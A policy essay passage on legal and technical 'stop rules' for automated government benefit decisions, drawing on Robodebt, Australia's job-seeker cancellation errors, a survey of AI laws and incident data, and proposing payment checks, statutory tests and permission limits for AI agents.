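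An outsider can more easily check whether an impact assessment exists than whether a program is too risky, which people can argue about for months. But a program with complete paperwork can still suspend the wrong people. The agency's own chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, so an official of the agency that wants to keep the system running decides whether it must stop.

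Executive directives are also easy to replace. M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum from the previous administration, which had set a December 2024 deadline for stopping non-compliant AI. The new administration kept the requirement and gave agencies another year, but it could as easily have dropped the requirement.

New York tried to put a similar rule into statute. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), signed in December 2024, required state agencies to assess their automated systems for discrimination and bias. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. Including the information was unusually good drafting, because switching off a biased model achieves little if staff keep working from a list of names it has already produced.

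However, the trigger was narrow, and a program that wrongly suspended one in five claimants would not have set it off if the rate was the same in every group. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the law towards an inventory of AI systems and disclosure of software used in employment decisions, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to what New York's agencies must do now.

### How rare binding stop rules are

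Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Few of the seven would help a benefits claimant. California's law is the most exact. If a company learns that a licensee has altered its AI system so that it can no longer label what it generates, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A legislature can therefore specify a trigger, a duty and a deadline, but this rule covers only missing labels. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency call for an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause to refuse. The power is meant to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and losing child benefit would seldom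 qualify.

Vietnam's law comes closest to what a benefits system needs. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the government's AI authority may call for a halt if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. It doesn't have to wait for the operator to admit a problem. But this power lasts only for a transitional period of 12 to 18 months. After that, the authority can require a suspension when a serious incident has occurred.

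The figure of seven in 40 needs some care because 13 of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, all dealing with much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or voluntary frameworks for companies. If the chatbot laws count as one, the figure is seven in 28.

More importantly, the survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now happen to involve AI. One is a Texas law that forbids firms reviewing medical treatment for insurers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". This stop condition is stronger than any in the AI Act. The 40 also don't include the 1988 matching law, Germany's limits on automated decisions, the American rule that delays tax levies during a dispute, M-25-21 or the LOADinG Act. The survey therefore shows that laws written for AI rarely specify how to stop it. Administrative law has many more stop rules,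 and most of them are older than the software they now govern.

### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version Perez used contained 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and had two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

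In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 stopped in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A regulator or government ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or hosting company cut it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism in the system itself | 32 |

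Perez classes 340 of the 972 as cases in which somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 of them (80%) lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, and 126 lacked the technology. Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Researchers and defendants documented and litigated its flaws for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

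The database collects things that went wrong, so it leaves out most successful stops, and the 80% without a stop can't be taken as an estimate for AI in general. For example, the payroll check in HMRC's pilot prevented wrongful suspensions, and such a database would never have recorded that. A recorded stop may also have come late. The study counts Robodebt as stopped by a court, although by then the scheme had run for about three years and the government had already stopped raising debts by averaging.

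The finding on the legal gap is less reliable. In only 60% of incidents did the two models agree on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed, five needed correcting. The study also had a rule that classified harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reports that reversing the disputed cases settled by this rule would lower the legal share from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But both models cited the rule among their reasons in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would be 41%.

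Most of the incidents in the study have little in common with a benefits agency, and it provides little evidence of how often such agencies stop in time. Its distinction between missing technology and missing authority is still useful, because nearly all the cases in earlier sections involved missing authority. HMRC, Revenue NSW and the Australian welfare department could each have halted their systems in an afternoon, but no rule obliged them to and nobody outside the agency could insist.

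### Australia's unfinished framework

After Robodebt, Australia has had more reason than most countries to write such a rule. The royal commission on the scheme reported in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), it recommended that the government "should consider" a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government committed only to considering both.

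The existing law is a patchwork. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. A typical provision, added to social security law in 2001, lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Some later provisions include safeguards, while others only give permission.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has published a guide to automated decisions since 2007, and a government policy on AI, last revised in December 2025, sets requirements for agencies. The policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney 2026) argues that neither is enough, because the guide is voluntary and the AI policy is not backed by statute. The AI policy also covers only AI, so it would not cover Robodebt or the aged care tool that assessors couldn't override.

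On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Russian technology site iXBT noted in *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) that almost everything about the framework was undecided, including which systems it would cover, whether it would bind contractors, how people would appeal and who would enforce it.

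Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill seven weeks later, on 7 September. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation. It would also require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with the power to override them, and give people a fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

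Neither description mentions a duty to halt. For high-risk decisions, which include cancelling a welfare payment, Chaney's policy paper proposes that a human must check the result and may change it. If the check has to happen before the money stops, this is a case-level stop. If it can happen afterwards, Dora goes without her benefit during a quick review. That is the act-first view with a better complaints process. Adding a sentence that keeps the payment in place until the review ends would remove the doubt. The proposals also include regular testing, but a test that finds a 30% error rate doesn't stop anything unless the law says what must happen next.

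The bill has little chance of passing. According to Kate Chaney MP's summary of the press coverage, the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, which a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said should be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney points out that the government already consulted on the subject in 2024 and early 2025. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes Patricia Sparrow, head of the advocacy group Council on the Ageing, objecting that government shouldn't automate important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

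Meanwhile, agencies have continued to automate. iTnews reported that of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed doing so on their websites. Claimants can't invoke a stop rule against a program they don't know exists. A change to privacy law will help a little from 10 December 2026. Privacy policies will then have to disclose what personal information such programs use and what types of decisions they make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

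In November the government also announced a new AI regulator. Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists measures the regulator is likely to enforce, including compulsory reporting of AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. These measures wouldn't cover most federal automation, which the Attorney-General's Department describes as relatively simple systems that apply fixed rules.

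### Who should choose the numbers

Most of the stop conditions in earlier sections contain a number, such as a cut-off score, a deadline or the error rate at which a program must halt. Whoever sets the limit on errors decides how many people may lose their income by mistake. If an agency automatically suspends payments to 5,000 people a month, a limit of 10% allows up to 500 wrongful suspensions a month, and a limit of 2% allows up to 100.

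This is a good argument for leaving the choice to the legislature. Choosing the number means deciding how much harm the public will accept in return for savings, and voters can remove the legislators who made that decision. A statute is also hard to abandon quietly. HMRC could move its payroll check without telling anyone, but it would have had to ask Parliament to change an Act. A statute can also give Dora a right she can enforce in court, which an internal policy normally can't.

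Legislatures are slow, though, and they don't know the programs. More than three years after the royal commission reported, Australia had only a private member's bill and a commitment to develop a framework. A numerical threshold that suits a travel-record match may be far too lax for a model that predicts fraud, and no parliament will debate each system every year. Legislatures also don't reliably favour caution. Australia's parliament passed the law that lets software exercise discretion over disability support, and Britain's loosened the limits on automated decisions.

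An agency has the error rates if anyone does, can change a cut-off the same day, and understands which checks its staff can carry out. It makes sense to let it tighten a limit when a batch of bad data arrives. But it saves money when it sets the limit too high, and claimants bear most of the harm. Vague limits also give it more discretion. When the Australian government finally allowed people to overrule the aged care tool, Kate Chaney MP complained that they could do so only if a result was "clearly incorrect". An assessor who thinks someone needs six more hours of help than the tool allows must therefore also decide whether the error is clear enough to overrule.

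The case for an independent regulator rests partly on Robodebt, which the government ran for three years even though a statute prohibited it from the start. Chaney concludes that independent oversight is among the most important parts of any framework, because someone has to notice when the law is breached. A regulator could also compare agencies, and would see that a risk one department called "remote" was a known fault in another.

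A regulator may be too cautious, because it shares the blame for the next scandal if it sets the limit too high, while the unrecovered overpayments from a limit set too low appear in another body's budget. After the drilling halt, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The judge who blocked the halt had complained that it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that failed. Regulators can also lack the means to act. Perez notes that California and New York require AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office, but neither law specifies what the office should do with the report or ensures that it has the power or expertise to intervene.

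The best arrangement probably gives each body the work it does best. The legislature should set the rules that express a right. It should specify which facts trigger a halt and which actions the halt bars, require payments to continue during the halt, and establish that silence alone proves nothing. These rules change slowly and apply to any program, whether or not it counts as AI. The regulator should set the error limit for each type of system, after publishing its reasoning and the agency's objections, and should be able to order a programme-level stop. The agency should measure errors and remain free to halt before the limit is reached. Only the regulator should be able to grant a waiver, and every waiver should expire.

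When the work is divided, each body may wait for the others. The AI Act spreads the power to halt among the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the regulator, and Perez points out that it specifies the order in which they must inform each other but not who must act first. A statute can prevent this by barring a program from suspending anyone without official review if the regulator hasn't set a limit for the system within six months. An agency that wanted to automate would then have a strong reason to give the regulator its error rates, and a short-staffed regulator would delay automation without leaving people unprotected.

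## Making software and agencies obey the rule

A statute or a regulator's limit protects Dora only if the payment system follows it. In April 2022 a new Australian law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling her benefit. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling benefits automatically for more than two years.

### One word in the law

The law concerns the demerit scheme for unemployed people. In the penalty zone, a job seeker loses one week's payment for her first failure and two weeks' for her second. For the third, the government cancels her benefit, and she has to apply again and go four weeks without payment. Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia decides whether she had a reasonable excuse.

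Until 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if she had no excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), this meant an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. A memorandum for the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

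Officials never considered this, and the software had nowhere to record an answer. The system cancelled the payment as soon as an official entered a failure without a reasonable excuse. It did this 985 times, to 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service. An official had handled every case, so a rule that only required human involvement wouldn't have helped.

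### Ten months from warning to pause

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system, while Services Australia decides on the penalties.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR what removing "must" will change. DEWR replies that the bill isn't meant to change any processes. |
| April 2022 | The amendment takes effect, and neither agency changes the software. |
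| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another issue point out the problem. |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice. |
| July 2024 | DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement. |
| September 2024 | DEWR receives the final advice. |
| November 2024 | DEWR tells the Commonwealth Ombudsman. |

DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia noticed the missing word but could not produce a record of why it dropped the concern.

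DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* says it "became clear" in July 2024 that the decisions might be invalid. That is consistent with a warning in September 2023, but the warning should be enough to trigger a stop condition. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September, but thought DEWR knew enough to do so by March 2024 and had passed the risk on to job seekers.

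The likely cost favours pausing in September, when the warning came. The system was cancelling about 36 benefits a month, or about 360 over the ten months if the rate was steady. DEWR later repaid 604 people an average of A$1,445. At that average, pausing would have cost about A$520,000, even if every cancellation had been justified.

### The safeguard that parliament ordered

The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services. The law set no deadline. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, but after the Robodebt royal commission reported, the secretary deferred the framework to keep it consistent with government-wide rules on automation, which Australia still lacks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said DEWR could have made the framework and revised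 it later.

DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and aims to bring it into force in 2027, five years after the law required it. The draft sets out principles, which might not have prevented the original mistake, because a programmer can't tell from a general duty to act fairly that a field is missing. A law that requires safeguards should also bar the automated action until they exist.

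### What DEWR has repaired

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations and recommended immediate compensation for 651 people because the original decisions had ignored relevant information already in the records. The missing step therefore probably mattered in about two thirds of cases. DEWR asked others for more evidence, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman called unfair because people had to track down old documents to correct the government's mistake.

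The software has deeper problems. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) examined whether the system followed the department's policy and business rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports its conclusion that nobody could give assurance about the system's decisions in its current form. (Deloitte has since corrected the review twice, the first time because of wrong footnotes and references.)

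In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for repairs, much of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that officials will consider a person's circumstances, such as domestic violence or a risk of homelessness, before they reduce or cancel a payment. A required field and a few tests would have cost far less, although the money covers much more than this one fault.

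### Putting the check in front of the payment

An agency usually has several ways to stop a payment, such as a matching program, a caseworker or old code that reacts to a change of address. The check therefore belongs in the part of the payment system that every request to stop a payment must pass through, and it has to run before the payment file goes to the bank. If the check breaks down, payments should continue.

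For Dora's benefit, the rule could look like this:

```
BEFORE suspending, reducing or ending a payment
because of a travel record:

  IF evidence, reply_status, official or reasons is blank
      HALT "missing information"
  IF evidence is neither "second source confirms absence"
     nor "60-day search found nobody"
      HALT "unconfirmed record"
  IF reply_status is "unread" or "disputed"
      HALT "reply not dealt with"
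  IF official has no power to change the result
      HALT "no real review"
  OTHERWISE ALLOW

ON HALT: keep paying, log the case and the reason,
         tell the owner, start the 30-day clock
```

The matching program submits a request to suspend Dora's benefit. It enters "travel record only" as the evidence and leaves the fields for the official and the reasons blank, so the first test halts the request and she is paid as usual. The next day, a clerk in a hurry enters his own name, gives "emigrated" as the reason and marks the reply as "none". The request passes the first test, but the second halts it because the only evidence is still the travel record.

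Martin, another invented claimant, did move to Spain in April. He confirms this in his reply to the agency's letter and encloses proof of his daughter's enrolment at a school in Valencia. An official with the power to change the result reads the reply and records the enrolment as the second source. The request passes all four tests, and the payment stops that night.

The code can check whether someone has filled in a field, but not whether the entry is true. The official should have to attach the document that confirms the absence, and the system should count the 60 days from its own record of when the letter went out. Required fields also need to start blank. If a programmer sets every reply to "none" by default, the software will treat an unopened letter as silence.

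### Tests written from the statute

DEWR did test its software before each release, but against the department's own business rules. Nobody had updated those for the new law, so the software could pass every test while breaking it. Tests written from the amended section would have exposed the fault:

| Test case | Correct result | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| The job seeker has a reasonable excuse | Keep paying | Kept paying |
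| She has no excuse, and nobody has considered her circumstances | Halt | Cancelled |
| She has no excuse but came that afternoon, and the official thinks cancellation is too harsh | Keep paying | Cancelled once the official recorded the failure |
| She has no excuse, and the official considers her circumstances and decides to cancel | Cancel | Cancelled |

Someone other than the programmers should write these tests, with at least one for every "must", "may" and "unless" in the section. Each test should be labelled with the section's number. When parliament amends that section, its tests expire, and the automated action halts until someone rewrites the tests and the software passes them. Under this rule, the cancellations would have stopped on 8 April 2022.

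One test should check whether a stop order stops automatic cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments after the secretary had ordered a pause. These cancellations came under a separate rule for people who fail to get back in touch with employment services. DEWR paused that rule in September 2024. The payment system should have a pause switch, and as soon as staff turn it on, they should try to cancel an invented person's benefit.

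### A log, an owner and control over changes

The system should log every halt and every override, meaning a decision to go ahead despite a halt. Each entry should record the case, the time, the test that failed, the software version, who cleared the halt and on what evidence, and how long the affected person waited. Staff should be able to add to the log but not edit it. Every override should need a second official's approval.

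The rule also needs a named person who has to act when something looks wrong. DEWR admitted that responsibility for checking the job-seeker system was scattered across its legal, policy and operational teams. The Ombudsman recommended a "placemat" setting out everyone's role when the agencies draft legislation. That should help, but staff could all have a copy and still each assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. The named person could be required to halt the action within five working days of a written legal warning, unless a lawyer signs advice that the action is lawful.

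Agencies can weaken a check without touching its code, as HMRC did when it moved its payroll check to the end of the enquiry. The approval a change needs should therefore depend on its effect. Before a release, the agency could run last month's 10,000 proposed suspensions through both the old and the new version. If the old version halts 420 and the new one only 95, the release must wait until the owner and someone outside the delivery team have looked at the cases that would no longer halt and approved the change in writing. A change that only adds halts could go live after the ordinary tests.

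Repairs need this control too. DEWR found two errors that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. Its fixes caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* later limited IT changes to essential ones, with thorough testing beforehand. This restriction makes sense for an unstable system, as long as any penalty that depends on a known fault stays paused until the fix is ready.

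### Agents that carry out several steps

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, chooses the steps itself and carries them out through other programs. An agent told to resolve Dora's travel flag might read her file, search payroll records, write to her, conclude that she has left, suspend her benefit and inform the housing office. If it gets each of the six steps right 97% of the time, and mistakes are independent, about one run in six will contain a mistake.

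Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends giving agents no more access than they need, recording what they do and making each action reversible. It suggests that a person approve sensitive actions beforehand, such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. Elsewhere a person can watch the agent work and step in, or audit it afterwards. For Dora's case, the permissions might be:

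| Action | What the agent may do | Whether the agency can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read her claim file | Go ahead | Nothing to undo |
| Search payroll records | Go ahead, for Dora only | Nothing to undo |
| Ask her whether she travelled | Send an approved letter | Partly, with a second letter |
| Suspend her benefit | Propose it to an official | Fully, until the payment file goes to the bank |
| Tell the housing office that she has left | Propose it to an official | Not once the office has acted |

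The agent's login should enforce these limits by preventing the agent from changing a payment without an official's approval. Each approval should cover one action in one case and expire after a day. A written instruction not to suspend anyone is weaker, because a model may misread it or cause a suspension indirectly. For example, it could change Dora's address to one in Spain, which might make an older program stop her benefit. The check in the payment system would also halt that program's request to stop the benefit.

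The Australian guidance also describes a supervisor agent that monitors other agents and can trigger a "kill switch" when they breach a threshold. That could help staff notice strange behaviour early. But a supervisor built on the same model as the other agents may make the same mistakes, so ordinary code should control the payments.

Steps that look safe separately can still add up to a risky process. To measure this in a bank, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose calculating the share of a process's working time that is automated and giving a warning at 80%. If Dora's case takes an hour by hand and an agent does 50 minutes of it, the figure is 83%. However, the warning disappears if regulation requires a human at any step. A rule that an official must check the wording of the letter would therefore cancel the warning, even if nobody checked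 the suspension.

The paper's limits reflect the judgement of Santander's AI lab and its examples are stylised, so an agency shouldn't simply copy the 80%. The paper's combined test is more useful. If a job has four risks that each score 0.65, each passes its separate limit of 0.70, but their average is above the combined limit of 0.60, so a human has to supervise. An agency could use the same approach to halt an agent's run after several small doubts, such as an old address, a slightly different spelling of the name and a missing payslip.

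### Why public bodies have stopped whole systems

Halting cases one at a time isn't enough when the fault affects everyone. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study, covers 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Governments stopped 31 of them when they were already in use and only 12 during development or after a pilot. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many on facial recognition.

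Most stops had several causes. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 stops, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, media investigations to 24, legal action to 19 and a critical official review to 12. The study does not name an error rate exceeding a preset limit as a reason for any stop. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge.

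The study probably exaggerates the role of the press, because the researchers found some of their cases by searching media reports. An agency that quietly dropped a bad program would rarely appear among those cases. Even so, the study suggests that people outside the agency often have to do a great deal of work before a harmful system stops. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better by inviting an independent review of a predictive policing system during a trial, and it then decided not to adopt the system.

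### What should trip a programme-level stop

The levels in this table are illustrations. An agency would set its own from a pilot, within the regulator's limits.

| Measure | Possible level | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals in a random sample of cases | More than 10% | Reviewers may share the program's mistake |
| Complaints per 1,000 actions | Twice the rate in the pilot | People who can't get through aren't counted |
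| Unprocessed replies | The oldest is more than ten working days old | Staff may close letters without reading them |
| Legal warning, or a failed test written from the statute | One | The warning may turn out to be wrong |

The job-seeker cancellations could easily have passed the first three measures. About 36 people a month lost their benefits this way, too few for a surge in complaints. Services Australia had a quality check that looked for decisions without legal support, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful. A sample reviewed by the same staff would have produced few reversals. A single serious legal warning should therefore be enough to trigger a halt.

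A high reversal rate elsewhere in the process can also be a warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has told DEWR to analyse how often officials overturn contractors' decisions. A rule could then halt further demerits from any contractor whose decisions are overturned more often than a set limit.

The owner, the head of either agency and the regulator should each be able to order a stop alone. Restarting should require agreement from the agency and someone outside it. In Australia, the same official decides whether to stop and whether to restart.

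The order must also cover everything that takes money from people. DEWR paused cancellations but let suspensions continue, which leave people without money until they get back in touch. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that automated systems and contractors could still suspend payments during the pause. Citing DEWR's data, it reports that suspension notices from contractors rose from 504,000 in one quarter to 618,000 in the next while the Ombudsman was investigating. Not every notice leads to a suspension, since people have five business days to respond, but 618,000 is a large number for a programme whose software was under review.

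### Restarting in stages

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's current secretary, Duggan (2026), promised to resume each type of penalty only once he was satisfied that it would operate lawfully. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a notice, and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to resume the remaining penalties, including the cancellations that affected the 964 people, in early 2027.

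From December 2020, the software also counted the four weeks in the four-week rule from the wrong notice, which gave people about two days too few. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says the department has corrected the dates and rewritten the notices to include what people have to do, by when, and how to ask for a review.

Critics disagree with DEWR about how much harm this fault did. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. DEWR replies that a large majority of those who didn't get back in touch reported having a job three months later. Both could be right, because a cancellation can be unlawful without costing someone money they still needed. The two missing days mattered most to people who would have responded just before the correct deadline, and neither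 claim measures how many of them there were.

DEWR restarted cancellations in stages, but it began with one of the largest categories. The Antipoverty Centre reports more than 80,000 cancellations under the four-week rule in a single year, roughly 180 times the yearly rate of the cancellations that remain paused. DEWR may have started there because the repair was simpler. A safer approach would also cap the number of cancellations, as HMRC did when it restarted with 50 enquiries a week. DEWR could cancel 100 benefits in the first week, check every one, and double the number only if nearly all were correct.

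The restart conditions should cover the help people need as well as the software. The advocacy groups say callers to DEWR's main helpline routinely wait more than three hours. The system treats someone who gives up after two hours the same as someone who never called. Cancellations should therefore stay paused whenever typical waits exceed, say, 20 minutes. The groups also object, fairly, that the restart came before the Digital Protections Framework, which was meant to protect people from automated penalties like these.

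### Triggers that never fire

An agency could build all these checks and still set them so that they never halt anything. It could put the error limit at 40%, accept almost any document as a second source, or call a suspension a "temporary hold" that falls outside the rule.

An outside auditor can test whether the check works. Each month the auditor could send 100 invented cases, 50 of which should halt, through the live check without telling staff which cases are invented. The payment system would have to recognise the invented cases at the last moment so that no letters or money went out. If any of the 50 that should halt got through, the regulator would hear about it the same day.

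That test wouldn't catch an agency that had defined "second source" too loosely. Suppose the software receives 10,000 proposed suspensions in a month, halts 30 of them and allows the rest. The auditor checks 400 of those it allowed and finds that 32, or 8%, had no real second source. That suggests the software should have halted about 800 of the suspensions it allowed, so the trigger caught fewer than 4% of the cases it should have.

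Agencies should also publish how many actions they proposed, how many were halted and why, how many halts officials overrode, and how long people waited. A fall in the halt rate from 12% to 2% could come from better data or from a weaker trigger, and the audit would show which. Waiting times matter because an agency could also halt far too many actions to look careful.

DEWR plans to publish a monitoring register for its framework and update it once a year. Annual updates are too slow for an automated system, and monthly figures would be better. Even at 36 cancellations a month, more than 400 people could lose their benefits between updates, and HMRC suspended benefits for nearly 24,000 in three months.

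Someone outside the agency needs the power to order a pause, because publishing figures doesn't stop automated action. The Commonwealth Ombudsman heard about the job-seeker cancellations 14 months after DEWR's lawyers raised them, and could only recommend changes. Agencies should have to pass serious legal warnings to the regulator within days, and the regulator should be able to halt the action while the lawyers work out whether it is lawful.

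The order could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator published evidence for renewing it, to guard against over-caution. Mistakenly pausing the job-seeker cancellations for 30 days would have cost about A$52,000.
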